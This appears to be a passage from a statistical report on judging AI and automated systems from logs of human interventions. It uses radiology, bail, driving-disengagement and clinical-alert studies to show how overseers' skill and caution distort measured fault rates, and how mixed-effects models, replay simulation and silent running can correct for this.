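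Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* points out that a radiologist with sicker patients might have more diagnoses and more misses without being any less skilled. Across all the sites, the radiologists who diagnosed most often had slightly higher-risk patients. But at the 44 well-matched sites that difference was negligible, and the link between diagnoses and misses was even stronger. The link also held for all 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics that Chan and colleagues controlled for.

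### How low skill leads to more interventions

Chan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which radiologists differ in both skill and preferences. Each radiologist forms an impression of how likely pneumonia is, and skill is the correlation between that impression and the patient's true condition. This correlation averages 0.85 and ranges from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Preferences are the weight a radiologist gives to a missed case relative to an unnecessary diagnosis, and the average radiologist acts as if a missed case were 6.71 times as bad.

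When misses are this costly, a less skilled person has good reason to intervene more often. Take two overseers with the same preferences and a fault rate of 5%. If a miss is 6.71 times as bad as a needless intervention, both should intervene whenever they think the chance of a fault is above 13%. The skilled one can confidently dismiss most harmless cases, while the other remains unsure about many of them and intervenes to be safe. In the equal-curve model of signal detection theory, they would produce these records:

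| Detection skill, d′ | Share of cases with an intervention | Share of cases with a missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The less skilled overseer looks more cautious but misses more than twice as many faults. A company that hired people for their high intervention rates, taking these as a sign of caution, could end up with less skilled overseers.

In the model of the radiologists, giving everyone the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same preferences would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on miss rates. The 39% and 29% come from separate simulations, each of which removes one difference and keeps the other, so they don't add up to 100%. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions about how impressions vary. The conclusion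 that skill differs at all is firmer because it follows from the link between diagnoses and misses.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a rule that made every radiologist use the same cut-off. Unnecessary diagnoses fell, but missed cases rose, and the rule did more harm than good because less skilled radiologists could no longer allow for their own uncertainty. Combining two radiologists' impressions instead closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, although this is an upper limit because the simulation assumed that the two radiologists' errors were independent. Similarly, a company that made all its safety drivers take over equally often might make its cars less safe, even if its figures became more uniform.

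### Judges and the assumption of equal skill

Some judges release more than 90% of defendants before trial and others release just 50%, according to *Simple rules for complex decisions*. When cases are assigned to judges at random, economists have long used such differences as a natural experiment on the effects of the decision. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain this method, called a *leniency design*, in *Leniency Designs*. The method leaves out differences in the judges' skill.

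Suppose a court randomly assigns defendants to a strict judge, who detains 50% of them, or a lenient one, who detains 10%. A year later, 30% of the strict judge's defendants are out of work, compared with 26% of the lenient judge's. The strict judge detains 40 more defendants per hundred, and 4 more per hundred are out of work. Dividing 4 by 40 suggests detention raises a defendant's chance of being out of work by ten percentage points.

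If detention affects some defendants differently from others, this calculation needs an assumption called *monotonicity*. Here it means that the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient judge would, and some others. For a larger group of judges, the assumption is that they all rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for detention. In signal detection terms, the judges have the same impressions but different thresholds.

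This assumption fails when judges differ in skill, because a less skilled judge puts some defendants in the wrong order. The strict judge may then release a few people whom the lenient judge would detain. The 40-point gap is then the net of disagreements in both directions, and the division no longer gives the average effect of detention on any identifiable group. The result can even have the wrong sign. Applied to the radiologists, the method would imply that a pneumonia diagnosis, which usually brings antibiotics, makes a patient more likely to return with untreated pneumonia.

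The usual checks test whether radiologists with high diagnosis rates diagnose more patients in every subgroup, such as each age group. These checks did not detect the problem because the radiologists differed in how well they recognised pneumonia, and no recorded patient characteristic could reveal that difference.

Economists have since proposed weaker assumptions. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) develops a test of the standard assumption and proposes a weaker one, *average monotonicity*, which requires only that the judges who would detain a given defendant are stricter, on average, than those who would release that defendant. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) proposes another weaker assumption, which allows skill to differ between judges with different observed characteristics.

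The size of the problem varies between professions. *Leniency Designs* cites research by Sigstad on courts where several judges decide the same case. Those judges often violated strict monotonicity, but not badly enough to bias the results much. The radiologists violated even average monotonicity, because low skill and high diagnosis rates went together. Anyone who wants to assume that safety drivers or clinicians differ only in caution would therefore have to test that assumption for that group.

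### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Bail decisions have the same selective-labels problem as takeovers, because a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that person. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem as a difference between two probabilities. We want P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of a bad outcome given the recorded facts X, but the data give only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the decision let the outcome happen.

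A system's measured reliability can differ greatly from its true reliability when the overseer notices something that the record omits. Suppose a safety driver takes over in heavy rain whenever the road markings look faint, but the log records only the rain. The rainy trips without a takeover would then be the easier ones, and the car would seem better in rain than it is.

Assigning cases at random to people with different thresholds for intervening recovers some of the outcomes that interventions hide. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes bail studies that use differences in judges' leniency this way. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would detain, and the court then learns what they do. In a road test, a relaxed driver would let the car continue in situations where a cautious driver would take over. If trips are assigned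 at random, the relaxed driver's record is a fair sample of those situations.

The method can't recover outcomes for cases in which every overseer intervenes. *Learning under selective labels* develops a proposal to treat consistent decisions by experts as evidence that the decisions are right. That is reasonable if the experts agree because of their expertise. But if every driver takes over at a certain roundabout because the company trained them to, their agreement doesn't show that the car would have failed there. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses decision-makers who see information that isn't in the record, and obtains only a range of possible values for an algorithm's performance.

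### A range for the fault rate

The same reasoning gives a range for an AI system's fault rate. Suppose a company assigns the system's cases to two overseers at random and later finds all the faults they missed. Overseer 1 intervenes in 5% of cases and misses a fault in 1%. Overseer 2 intervenes in 8% and misses a fault in 2%.

Overseers either miss a fault or stop it. We know the share of cases with a missed fault, m, but not how many interventions were needed. The number could be anywhere from none of them to all of them, so

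m ≤ φ ≤ m + r

where r is the intervention rate. Overseer 1's record puts the fault rate between 1% and 6%, and overseer 2's puts it between 2% and 10%. Because chance gave both overseers the same mix of cases, one fault rate has to fit both records, and it must lie between 2% and 6%. Anyone who took overseer 2's intervention rate of 8% as the fault rate would certainly be wrong.

Each possible fault rate implies a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f for each overseer:

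| Fault rate, φ | Overseer 1: h | Overseer 1: f | Overseer 2: h | Overseer 2: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 4.1% | 0% | 8.2% |
| 4% | 75% | 2.1% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 6% | 83% | 0% | 67% | 4.3% |

Overseer 1 catches more faults and raises fewer false alarms whatever the true fault rate is. A lower threshold would give overseer 2 more interventions and fewer misses, so a difference in threshold alone can't explain this, and overseer 2 must be less skilled. The ends of the range are unlikely, because overseer 2 would never have stopped a fault or overseer 1 would never have intervened needlessly.

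Chan and colleagues calculated such a range for the share of patients with pneumonia. They divided the radiologists into ten groups by diagnosis rate, and the ranges for the groups overlapped between 1.5% and 7.3%. Using their full model, they estimate that 5.1% of patients had pneumonia, but that estimate depends on the extra assumptions about radiologists' impressions.

The range of possible fault rates can be narrower when an overseer seldom intervenes. In the earlier example of System A, which has a true fault rate of 0.1%, the cautious overseer's record is consistent with any fault rate from 0.003% to 0.5%. The relaxed overseer's record is consistent only with rates from 0.04% to 0.12%, because it contains few interventions that may have been unnecessary. Relaxed oversight is dangerous on the road, but it allows a more precise estimate of the car's fault rate if someone finds the faults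 the overseer missed.

The skill test can prove that two overseers differ in skill, but not that they are equally skilled. In the same example, the two overseers differ in skill, but the relaxed one intervenes less and misses more, which is what a higher threshold alone would produce.

### Applying the method to AI systems

The company has to assign shifts or cases at random. If experienced drivers pick the difficult routes, they may have more takeovers and more missed faults for that reason alone. An ordinary rota may be good enough if the company compares only people working at the same place and time. It can check whether it is by comparing conditions across drivers that they didn't influence, such as the weather, the route and the software version.

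A company using a coding agent could let the agent propose its actions first and then send each proposal to a randomly chosen reviewer. Assigning tasks to developers at random isn't enough, because developers write the instructions and so affect how many faults the agent commits.

The company also has to discover missed faults later, and discover the same share of them for every overseer. If it found only half of the faults that the two overseers in the example missed, their true miss rates would be 2% and 4%, and the range for the fault rate would be 4% to 7% instead of 2% to 6%. Missed faults are harder to discover in driving than in diagnosing pneumonia, because a patient whose pneumonia was missed tends to come back, while many driving faults leave no trace.

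Finally, each overseer needs enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 1% and 2%, the company would need about 2,300 cases per overseer. To tell apart System A's two overseers, whose miss rates are 0.003% and 0.04%, it would need roughly 25,000 each. The radiologists read about 1,460 X-rays each on average, but Chan and colleagues could look for a pattern across more than 3,000 radiologists.

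### Studies of people overseeing algorithms

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned overseers to a working AI system to compare their interventions. The best-known field trial in this area, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), varied essentially at random whether judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw an algorithm's risk score in bail cases. This shows how the score affects decisions, but not how judges differ in using it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that the analysis covered only one judge, so it had to simulate additional judges to study how assigning cases across them could bias such a trial.

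The nearest evidence on differences between overseers also comes from bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations, using quasi-experimental methods that account for selective labels. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. A simple count of overrides gives every judge's overrides the same weight, even though an override by one of the more accurate judges is evidence that the algorithm made a mistake and an override by most of the others is almost no evidence of one.

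A hospital study may eventually separate the skill of people who oversee a medical AI from their preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists before and after a US health system introduced a program that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the program's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when to trust the program or begun to defer to it too readily. Even after five years, some rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all.

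Part of that spread is probably chance. The program flagged about 11% of scans, and the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of seven. Many of them would therefore have had one flag or none. A radiologist who rejects one of two flags has a rejection rate of 50%.

Later scans are of little help in judging whether the radiologist or the program was right. The published figures imply that only 26 patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the program's flag. In eight of these patients, the radiologist and the program both found a clot on the second scan, but it could have formed after the first. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the near-random assignment of patients to estimate how the program affects radiologists' skill and how they balance missed clots against false alarms.

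## Statistical models that adjust ordinary logs for the overseer

Most companies and hospitals assign overseers to shifts and systems by rota rather than at random, and their logs usually show one overseer for each event. An analyst can still remove much of the overseers' influence from such a log if some overseers have watched more than one system or version.

Suppose two safety drivers, P and Q, test driving systems A and B over 20,000 km.

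| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver P** | 90 interventions in 9,000 km (10 per 1,000 km) | 5 in 1,000 km (5 per 1,000 km) |
| **Driver Q** | 40 in 1,000 km (40 per 1,000 km) | 180 in 9,000 km (20 per 1,000 km) |
| **Both drivers** | 130 in 10,000 km (13 per 1,000 km) | 185 in 10,000 km (18.5 per 1,000 km) |

Each driver intervenes half as often on B as on A, yet B looks 42% worse in the pooled figures. This happens because Q intervenes four times as often as P on either system, and Q drove nine-tenths of B's distance. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and comparing A and B separately for each driver removes it.

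The uneven rota still makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If interventions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for B's rate runs from 36% to 69% of A's. If both drivers had split their distance evenly between the systems, the interval would have been 40% to 62%. Most of the information for this estimate comes from Q's data, because P intervened only five times on B.

### The mixed-effects model

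With dozens of overseers and several systems, analysts make all these comparisons at once with a *mixed-effects model*:

log(rate) = system effect + overseer effect + conditions + overseer's experience

The rate is the number of interventions per kilometre, per alert or per turn of an agent's work. Effects that add on the log scale multiply the rate, so a system effect that is 0.69 lower halves the rate under every overseer. In the example, Q's overseer effect is 1.39 higher than P's, which corresponds to the fourfold difference between their rates.

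The model has to allow for exposure, since someone who drives twice as far should have about twice as many interventions. Ancker and colleagues, for instance, modelled the number of alerts each clinician accepted, with the number received as the exposure. When each record is a single yes-or-no decision, analysts usually model the log-odds of intervening, which nearly equal the log rate when interventions are rare.

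The conditions term covers the road, weather and traffic, for example, or the patient and the type of alert. It should leave out anything the system affects. If a better driving system keeps a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, an analyst who adjusts for the gap will remove part of the improvement from the estimate.

The experience term lets the rate change as overseers get used to the system. A single trend for all overseers may be too simple, because doctors' override rates at Samsung Medical Center rose by very different amounts. A fuller model estimates a separate trend for each overseer and can also let each overseer's rate vary from day to day. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) includes a similar term for language models that grade other systems' outputs, so that a judge can be stricter in one batch than in the next.

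### The overseer spread and partial pooling

The model is called "mixed" because it treats the two kinds of term differently. It estimates each system's effect separately, but treats the overseer effects as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width it also estimates. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.7, an overseer one standard deviation above the middle intervenes about twice as often as a typical overseer (e^0.7 ≈ 2), and one a standard deviation below intervenes about half as often. About 95% of overseers intervene at between a quarter and four times the typical rate. This spread matches the coefficient of variation of 0.8 in the earlier example of ten safety drivers.

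A road experiment near Munich found a slightly wider spread among ordinary drivers. In *Resuming manual control or not?* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017), 23 BMW employees drove the same route in a car with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Drivers could take control by braking or by pressing a button or the accelerator. The estimated standard deviation between drivers was 0.857 on the log-odds scale, so a driver one standard deviation above the middle took control about 2.4 times as often as a typical one. With so few drivers, the 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from about 1.6 to 3.5.

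The overseer effect in this experiment reflected more than caution. Drivers who often switched the system off also tended to press the accelerator often, apparently because the car was going slower than they wanted. The effect may also include differences between trips, since each person drove the route only once and the model left out the average traffic conditions.

Raw rates usually exaggerate the spread between overseers, because people with short records can have extreme rates by chance. *Separating variability in healthcare practice patterns from random error* points out that medical studies often present wide variation between doctors or hospitals as an opportunity to improve care, which only makes sense if the variation is real. In the Munich experiment, the number of times a driver switched the system off ranged from zero to seven, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Chance alone would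 give a standard deviation of about 1.5 if every driver had the same underlying rate and the same time with the system on.

*Partial pooling* deals with this by moving each overseer's estimate towards the middle, and moving it further when the record is short. On the log scale, the estimate is approximately

w × (overseer's own record) + (1 − w) × (typical overseer), with w = σ² / (σ² + 1/n)

where σ is the overseer spread and n is the overseer's number of interventions. Suppose σ is 0.7 and a typical driver intervenes 20 times per 1,000 km. A new driver has intervened four times in 100 km, which is a rate of 40. Then w is 0.66, and the model estimates the new driver's rate at about 32. If the driver keeps up the same pace until the record holds 400 interventions, w is above 0.99 and the estimate is very nearly 40.

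The alternative is to discard short records. Cha and colleagues, for example, left out doctors who received fewer than 60 alerts during the study. Partial pooling would keep these doctors in the analysis but give their records less weight.

Partial pooling works badly when few overseers have rates near the average. *Automating eligibility assessment and enrollment for sugammadex administration* examines software that identifies surgical patients who should receive sugammadex. Senior doctors working alone followed its recommendations either very often or very rarely. A model that assumes these rates follow a bell curve would pull its estimate for a newcomer towards a middling rate that hardly any of these doctors have.

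Pooling can also leave some of the confounding in place. The usual model assumes that cautious overseers aren't concentrated on one system, but Q, who is cautious, mostly watched system B. If the model underestimates Q's caution, it attributes the rest of that effect to system B. The error would be tiny with Q's 220 interventions, but it could matter in a team with short records. An analyst can avoid it by estimating each overseer's effect separately, without pooling. These *fixed effects* are noisier but don't rely on an assumption about who watched which system.

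### Overlap between overseers and systems

These models depend on overseers who have watched more than one system. If P had driven only A and Q had driven only B, the log would contain just two rates, 10 and 20 interventions per 1,000 km. Those rates could mean that B is twice as bad as A, or that the systems are equally good and Q intervenes twice as readily as P. They fit the truth in this example equally well, which is that B is half as bad and Q intervenes four times as readily. More driving by the same people on the same systems would not show which explanation is correct.

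Statistical software will often produce an estimate even when each version has its own crew. A mixed-effects model treats both crews as random samples from one pool of drivers and compares their averages. Even if that assumption is true, ten drivers per crew and a spread of 0.7 leave the ratio of the two rates uncertain by a factor of almost two in either direction, no matter how far everyone drives. If the company gave the new version to its veterans, the estimate is also biased, and the output will not show the bias.

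Differences between drivers are hardest to separate from differences between cars when comparing companies. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) models disengagements in California and gives rates of around 0.1 per thousand miles for Waymo and Cruise, 0.2 for Pony AI and 0.6 for Zoox. Even if the state's reports named the drivers, no model could determine how much of the sixfold gap came from the cars and how much from the drivers unless some drivers had worked for more than one of the companies.

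An analyst can compare two systems even if no overseer has watched both. For example, if overseer P has driven versions 1 and 2, and overseer Q has driven versions 2 and 3, version 2 links versions 1 and 3. Errors add up along such a chain, and if only one person links two crews, the whole comparison depends on that person behaving the same way with both versions.

A driver's experience causes a similar difficulty, because it grows while the software changes. If all drivers start on the same day and switch to each new version together, they are more experienced with each version than they were with the one before. An analyst then can't separate the effect of better software from the effect of the growing trust that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns about. It helps if drivers start at different times, because some are then new when a late version arrives. The company can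 also put an old version back on the road for a few trips.

### How far published estimates have moved

The clearest published example concerns an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 recorded interviews that reviewers scored between March and August 2026. The reviewers couldn't intervene, but the data have the same structure as a takeover log with changing drivers. Reviewer A scored interviews in every fortnightly batch, working alone until late May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch.

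Within the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The agent's raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, because B's arrival had lowered them. After adjustment for the reviewers, the gain was 0.102 a month. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month. Differences between batches explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batches and reviewers together explained 16.2%.

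The adjustment had the opposite effect on critical failures, such as a dropped session. B flagged these less often than A, so B's arrival exaggerated the improvement. The raw rate fell by 1.16 percentage points a month, while the adjusted rate fell by 0.78, a decline that was no longer statistically significant. The two reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on the agent's response delays but only 0.13 on how well it structured the conversation. Applying the same correction for B's strictness to every measure would therefore have given a misleading picture of which parts of the agent needed work.

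These estimates assume that the gap between the reviewers stayed constant. In the nine batches they shared, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more than chance would easily produce. But B was stricter every time and the gap showed no trend, so the assumption is good enough for measuring a change over several months, though not for judging a single batch.

Adjusting for the overseer also shrank an estimate of how habit affects responses to hospital alerts. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied 66,049 alerts that reminded 1,152 physicians in Singapore to review a patient's urinary catheter. They calculated a habit score from 0 to 1 that rose whenever a physician dismissed the alert and fell whenever the physician acted on it. In a model with no term for the physician, scores of 1 were associated with responses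 2.40 seconds faster than scores of 0. The difference fell to 1.31 seconds with partial pooling and 1.16 seconds with fixed effects. About half of the apparent effect of habit therefore came from lasting differences between physicians, some of whom were always quick to dismiss alerts.

Differences between physicians accounted for 72% of the unexplained variance in whether they dismissed the catheter alert, compared with 11% among the outpatient clinicians described earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The outpatient log covered many kinds of warning, whereas this was a single alert that returned every time a physician opened the patient's record until somebody dealt with it, so physicians who kept dismissing it received it repeatedly.

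Ancker and colleagues adjusted for clinicians' characteristics and workload rather than estimating an effect for each clinician. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts at 3.97 times the physicians' rate before the adjustment and 4.56 times after it. Women accepted them at 1.72 times the men's rate before and 0.85 times after, although neither ratio differed reliably from 1.

In some datasets the adjustment barely changes the result. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses annotators' ratings to compare evaluations by AI developers with those by outsiders. The developers' evaluations scored lower in all seven categories, both before and after the analysis adjusted for differences between annotators. Items varied much more than annotators did. In one category, the standard deviation was 1.50 for items and 0.31 for annotators. The adjustment may also widen an estimate's margin of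 error without changing the estimate itself. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' behaviour raised p-values, so studies needed more ratings to reach significance.

### Why same-overseer comparisons understate improvement

P and Q both intervened exactly half as often on the better system. Real overseers' interventions would seldom fall by exactly half, because their needless interventions continue when the faults disappear. The cautious overseer from the earlier examples stops 97% of faults and intervenes on 0.4% of harmless occasions. Suppose system A commits 1,000 faults in a million occasions and system B commits 500.

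| Interventions per million occasions | System A | System B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious overseer** | 4,966 | 4,483 | 11% more |
| **Relaxed overseer** | 800 | 500 | 60% more |
| **Actual faults** | 1,000 | 500 | 100% more |

Both overseers' intervention rates understate the improvement, by different amounts. The mixed-effects model assumes the same ratio for every overseer, so its estimate of the improvement would fall between 11% and 60%, closer to the cautious overseer's figure because that overseer makes most of the interventions. Letting the ratio vary by overseer would reveal the difference between them, but the true ratio would remain unknown because the log gives only four intervention rates, which depend on six unknowns: two fault rates, two hit rates and two false-alarm rates.

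Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them cancels the fixed rate of needless interventions, as in the earlier comparison of A and B. But if the fault rate is unknown, the cautious overseer's 483 fewer interventions could mean that half of the faults are gone or a tenth of them.

The needless interventions also make the improvement harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B, the cautious overseer would need to watch each system on about 320,000 occasions. An overseer who caught the same faults but never intervened needlessly would need about 50,000.

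The model also can't estimate from the log how cautious the overseers are as a group. If P and Q both became twice as ready to intervene, all four of their rates would double. The model would still estimate that B is half as bad as A and that Q is four times as ready to intervene as P, but both systems would look twice as bad as before. If a company told its drivers to take over at the first doubt and released new software on the same day, the model would attribute the extra takeovers to the software.

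Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the interviewing agent had improved or both reviewers had gradually relaxed their standards. Support tickets about interviews also became less common over the summer relative to tickets about technical problems, which makes it less likely that relaxed standards are the whole explanation.

### What a log has to record

| Field | Use in the model |
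|---|---|
| **Overseer identifier** | Links one person's events across systems and versions. A code works as well as a name. |
| **System version** | Shows which overseers have watched more than one version. |
| **Exposure** | Gives the distance, alerts or turns that each overseer supervised, including uneventful ones. |
| **Hours of experience** | Separates growing familiarity from changes in the software. |
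| **Time on shift** | Shows whether people intervene differently as they tire. |
| **Conditions** | Allows for difficult roads, patients or tasks. |
| **Type and time of intervention** | Distinguishes braking from accelerating, and a driver's decision from a handover by the software. |

The overseer identifier is the most important field in the log, but published data often lack it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* notes that public AI benchmarks often omit it too. An organisation could publish a code for each overseer that means nothing outside the dataset.

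Wang and Zhou had identifiers for each driver and each drive, so they could compare moments from the same drive, when the person and the car were the same. Takeovers were still linked to closing in too fast on the vehicle ahead, so lasting differences between drivers can't explain the link.

An overseer's experience with a system is easiest to measure when the log starts on the day the system is introduced. Wang and colleagues began collecting data when the hospital introduced the catheter alert, so they knew how many times each physician had seen it. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. If the log had begun a year later, many physicians would already have been fast, and an analyst might have mistaken their speed for a lasting trait.

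Time on shift needs its own field in the log because time of day is only a rough substitute. Viswanadham and colleagues found that the odds of a clinician acting on an alert fell by about 3% with each later hour of the working day, or about a fifth over eight hours. Their data don't show whether the odds fell because the clinicians were tired or because the later patients were different.

A log also needs to record conditions during uneventful periods. If it records rain only when a driver takes over, nobody can calculate the takeover rate in rain. Zhang and Esposito could adjust for the reviewers but not for changes in the jobs or applicants, because the interview recordings contained no information about either. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May, and from June more applicants arrived through search and advertising, so some of the agent's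 measured improvement may come from a different mix of applicants.

For interventions, the log should record when the driver first touches the brake or steering wheel, as well as when the system switches off. In the cases where Wang and Zhou's data included braking or steering, the driver had started doing so before the switch-off 65.6% of the time. The log should also record whether the person or the software ended automated driving. *Safety Case Templates* points out that a manufacturer may change the threshold at which the software hands over control, which would change the total number of interventions even if every driver behaved as before.

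## Measuring faults without relying on the overseer's decision

Even a complete log of interventions can't establish the fault rate, because the same counts fit many combinations of fault rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate. To find the right combination, a company or hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether the overseer stepped in. It can simulate what the system would have done if no one had intervened, hide the system's output, plant faults, remove the overseer, or have experts review interventions.

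### Expert review of interventions

A reviewer goes through the record of each intervention and decides whether the system was at fault. For a car, the record contains what the sensors detected and what the software planned to do. For a drug alert, it contains the patient's file and any reason the doctor gave for overriding it.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies. The research teams wrote criteria for each kind of alert, based on guidelines and published data, and revised them until they agreed. Reviewers then checked the overrides against patients' charts. Twelve of the studies name their reviewers' professions, and in six of those, pharmacists were the only reviewers. Pharmacists know the drugs well, but they hadn't examined the patients and may have judged some overrides differently from the doctors who had.

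Shared criteria help reviewers agree with one another, but the criteria can still be wrong. Two of the studies cover 2009 to 2011 and report almost the same override rate for drug-interaction alerts, 60.2% and 60.0%. Reviewers judged 12% of these overrides appropriate in the first study and 68.2% in the second. Reviewers within each team agreed closely, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.84. The teams may have sampled different alerts, but such a wide gap probably comes partly from different criteria. The judgments do seem to have some validity, since all five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after overrides judged inappropriate.

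Hindsight can also affect the verdict. A reviewer who has watched the whole recording knows that the pedestrian stayed on the pavement, which the safety driver couldn't have known. Ending the recording at the takeover prevents this, and mixing in clips without a takeover stops the reviewer from assuming that something went wrong. The software's plan is still relevant to the verdict. If it shows that the car was about to stop, the car was not at fault, even though the driver had good reason to intervene.

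Besides the logs, Seegert and colleagues suggest giving reviewers objective measures, such as the time left before a collision, and a short debrief from the driver.

Small reviewing errors can inflate the fault count when most interventions are needless. The cautious overseer of System A in the earlier examples intervenes 4,966 times in a million occasions, and 970 of these interventions are needed. A reviewer who recognises all 970 but also accepts 5% of the needless ones as needed will count about 1,170, a fifth too many. Reviewing interventions also can't reveal faults the overseer missed.

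### Replaying what the system would have done

A replay simulates the seconds after a takeover as if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* gives an early large example, covering 6.1 million miles with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019. Waymo used the following procedure:

1. Start the simulated car with the real car's position and speed at the takeover, and let the software version that was on board carry on from the recorded sensor data.
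2. Check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and run the simulation again.
4. If the two still touch, estimate how severe the impact would have been.

The third step prevents some false collisions. Suppose the Waymo car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and drives on. The car behind never slows in the recording, so in a simple replay it would run into the slowing Waymo car, but a real driver would probably have braked.

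Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, and 27 takeovers ended in contact in the simulation. Counting only real contacts would have left out more than half of the total. Five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag deployed or would have deployed, were simulated.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier estimate that one in five of Waymo's reported manual takeovers prevented a collision, because the two figures have different denominators. The Phoenix paper counts every time the automated mode ended, while California's reports covered a narrower set of safety-related events. If the 99.9% applies to these miles, the cars had more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo's California figure for the same year was one every 13,219 miles.

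Nobody can check such a simulation against what would have happened. The benchmark in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) therefore runs the same simulated world twice, changing only the car's movements. This gives a known answer to test predictions against, but only within a simulator.

The behaviour of other road users is a particular difficulty, which *DRARL* (2025) describes for researchers who want to train driving software on disengagements. Traffic that follows its recorded path can't react to anything the software does differently, but traffic that can react may no longer do whatever caused the driver to take over.

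Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined this choice in *AETHER* by testing four driving programs in reconstructed street scenes. Replaying recorded traffic inflated the overall collision rate but undercounted the collisions the test car caused. Evaluators who use a simple replay can therefore blame the software for crashes other vehicles caused and miss some of its own.

Waymo's model of human reactions reduces the first problem, but it always responds the same way to the same situation, while real drivers' reaction times vary. A slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a crash. Waymo describes the simulations as informative but not definitive.

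When the simulated car leaves its recorded path, the simulator may also have to create images that no camera took. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this, using a standard score for how well driving software detects objects. One program scored 0.380 on real images. With the best method, it scored 0.265 on reconstructed images from the recorded path and 0.242 on images from three metres to the side. A simulated crash may therefore happen because the software couldn't recognise a poorly drawn car. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same driving program's results varied with how the simulator drew the other vehicle.

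A simulator can miss real failures or produce failures that don't occur in reality. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the first problem *false confidence* and the second *false alarms*. They mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as how closely the sensor data matched and whether the car behaved the same way. Even those studies didn't necessarily show which differences would change a test's verdict.

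A company can test its own simulator by starting replays at moments when the driver did not intervene and comparing the results with what the car actually did next. Good agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because drivers tend to take over in unusual situations.

### Silent running

In *silent running*, software logs a system's outputs without showing them to anyone. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, used this method at four American health systems. Their software searched medical records for signs of 12 heart, lung and blood diseases that were missing from the patient's problem list, a summary of their conditions. For example, if a blood test suggested heart failure, an alert proposed adding it to the list.

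A random number generator determined which clinicians saw the alerts. For the others, the software logged each alert but kept it hidden.

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Apparently missing problems** | 298,817 | 288,832 |
| **Problems the clinician added** | 6,881 | 63,777 |
| **Share added** | 2.3% | 22.1% |

The hidden alerts measure how often clinicians add a diagnosis without prompting. Because the two groups were formed at random, about nine in ten of the additions after a visible alert happened because of the alert. An ordinary log of acceptances would contain the 22.1% rate for visible alerts but not the 2.3% rate for hidden ones, so it couldn't show this effect. Clinicians who saw the alerts also added 4.6 times as many of the 12 diagnoses overall, including some that no alert had suggested.

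The trial doesn't show how many of the alerts were correct. Clinicians didn't add the suggested problem after 77.9% of the visible alerts. Wright and colleagues think some of these alerts were wrong, but earlier chart reviews had led them to expect more acceptances. Clinicians may not have read the alerts, or may have thought updating the problem list was someone else's job. If every problem they added was correct, anywhere from zero to 78% of the visible alerts could have been wrong.

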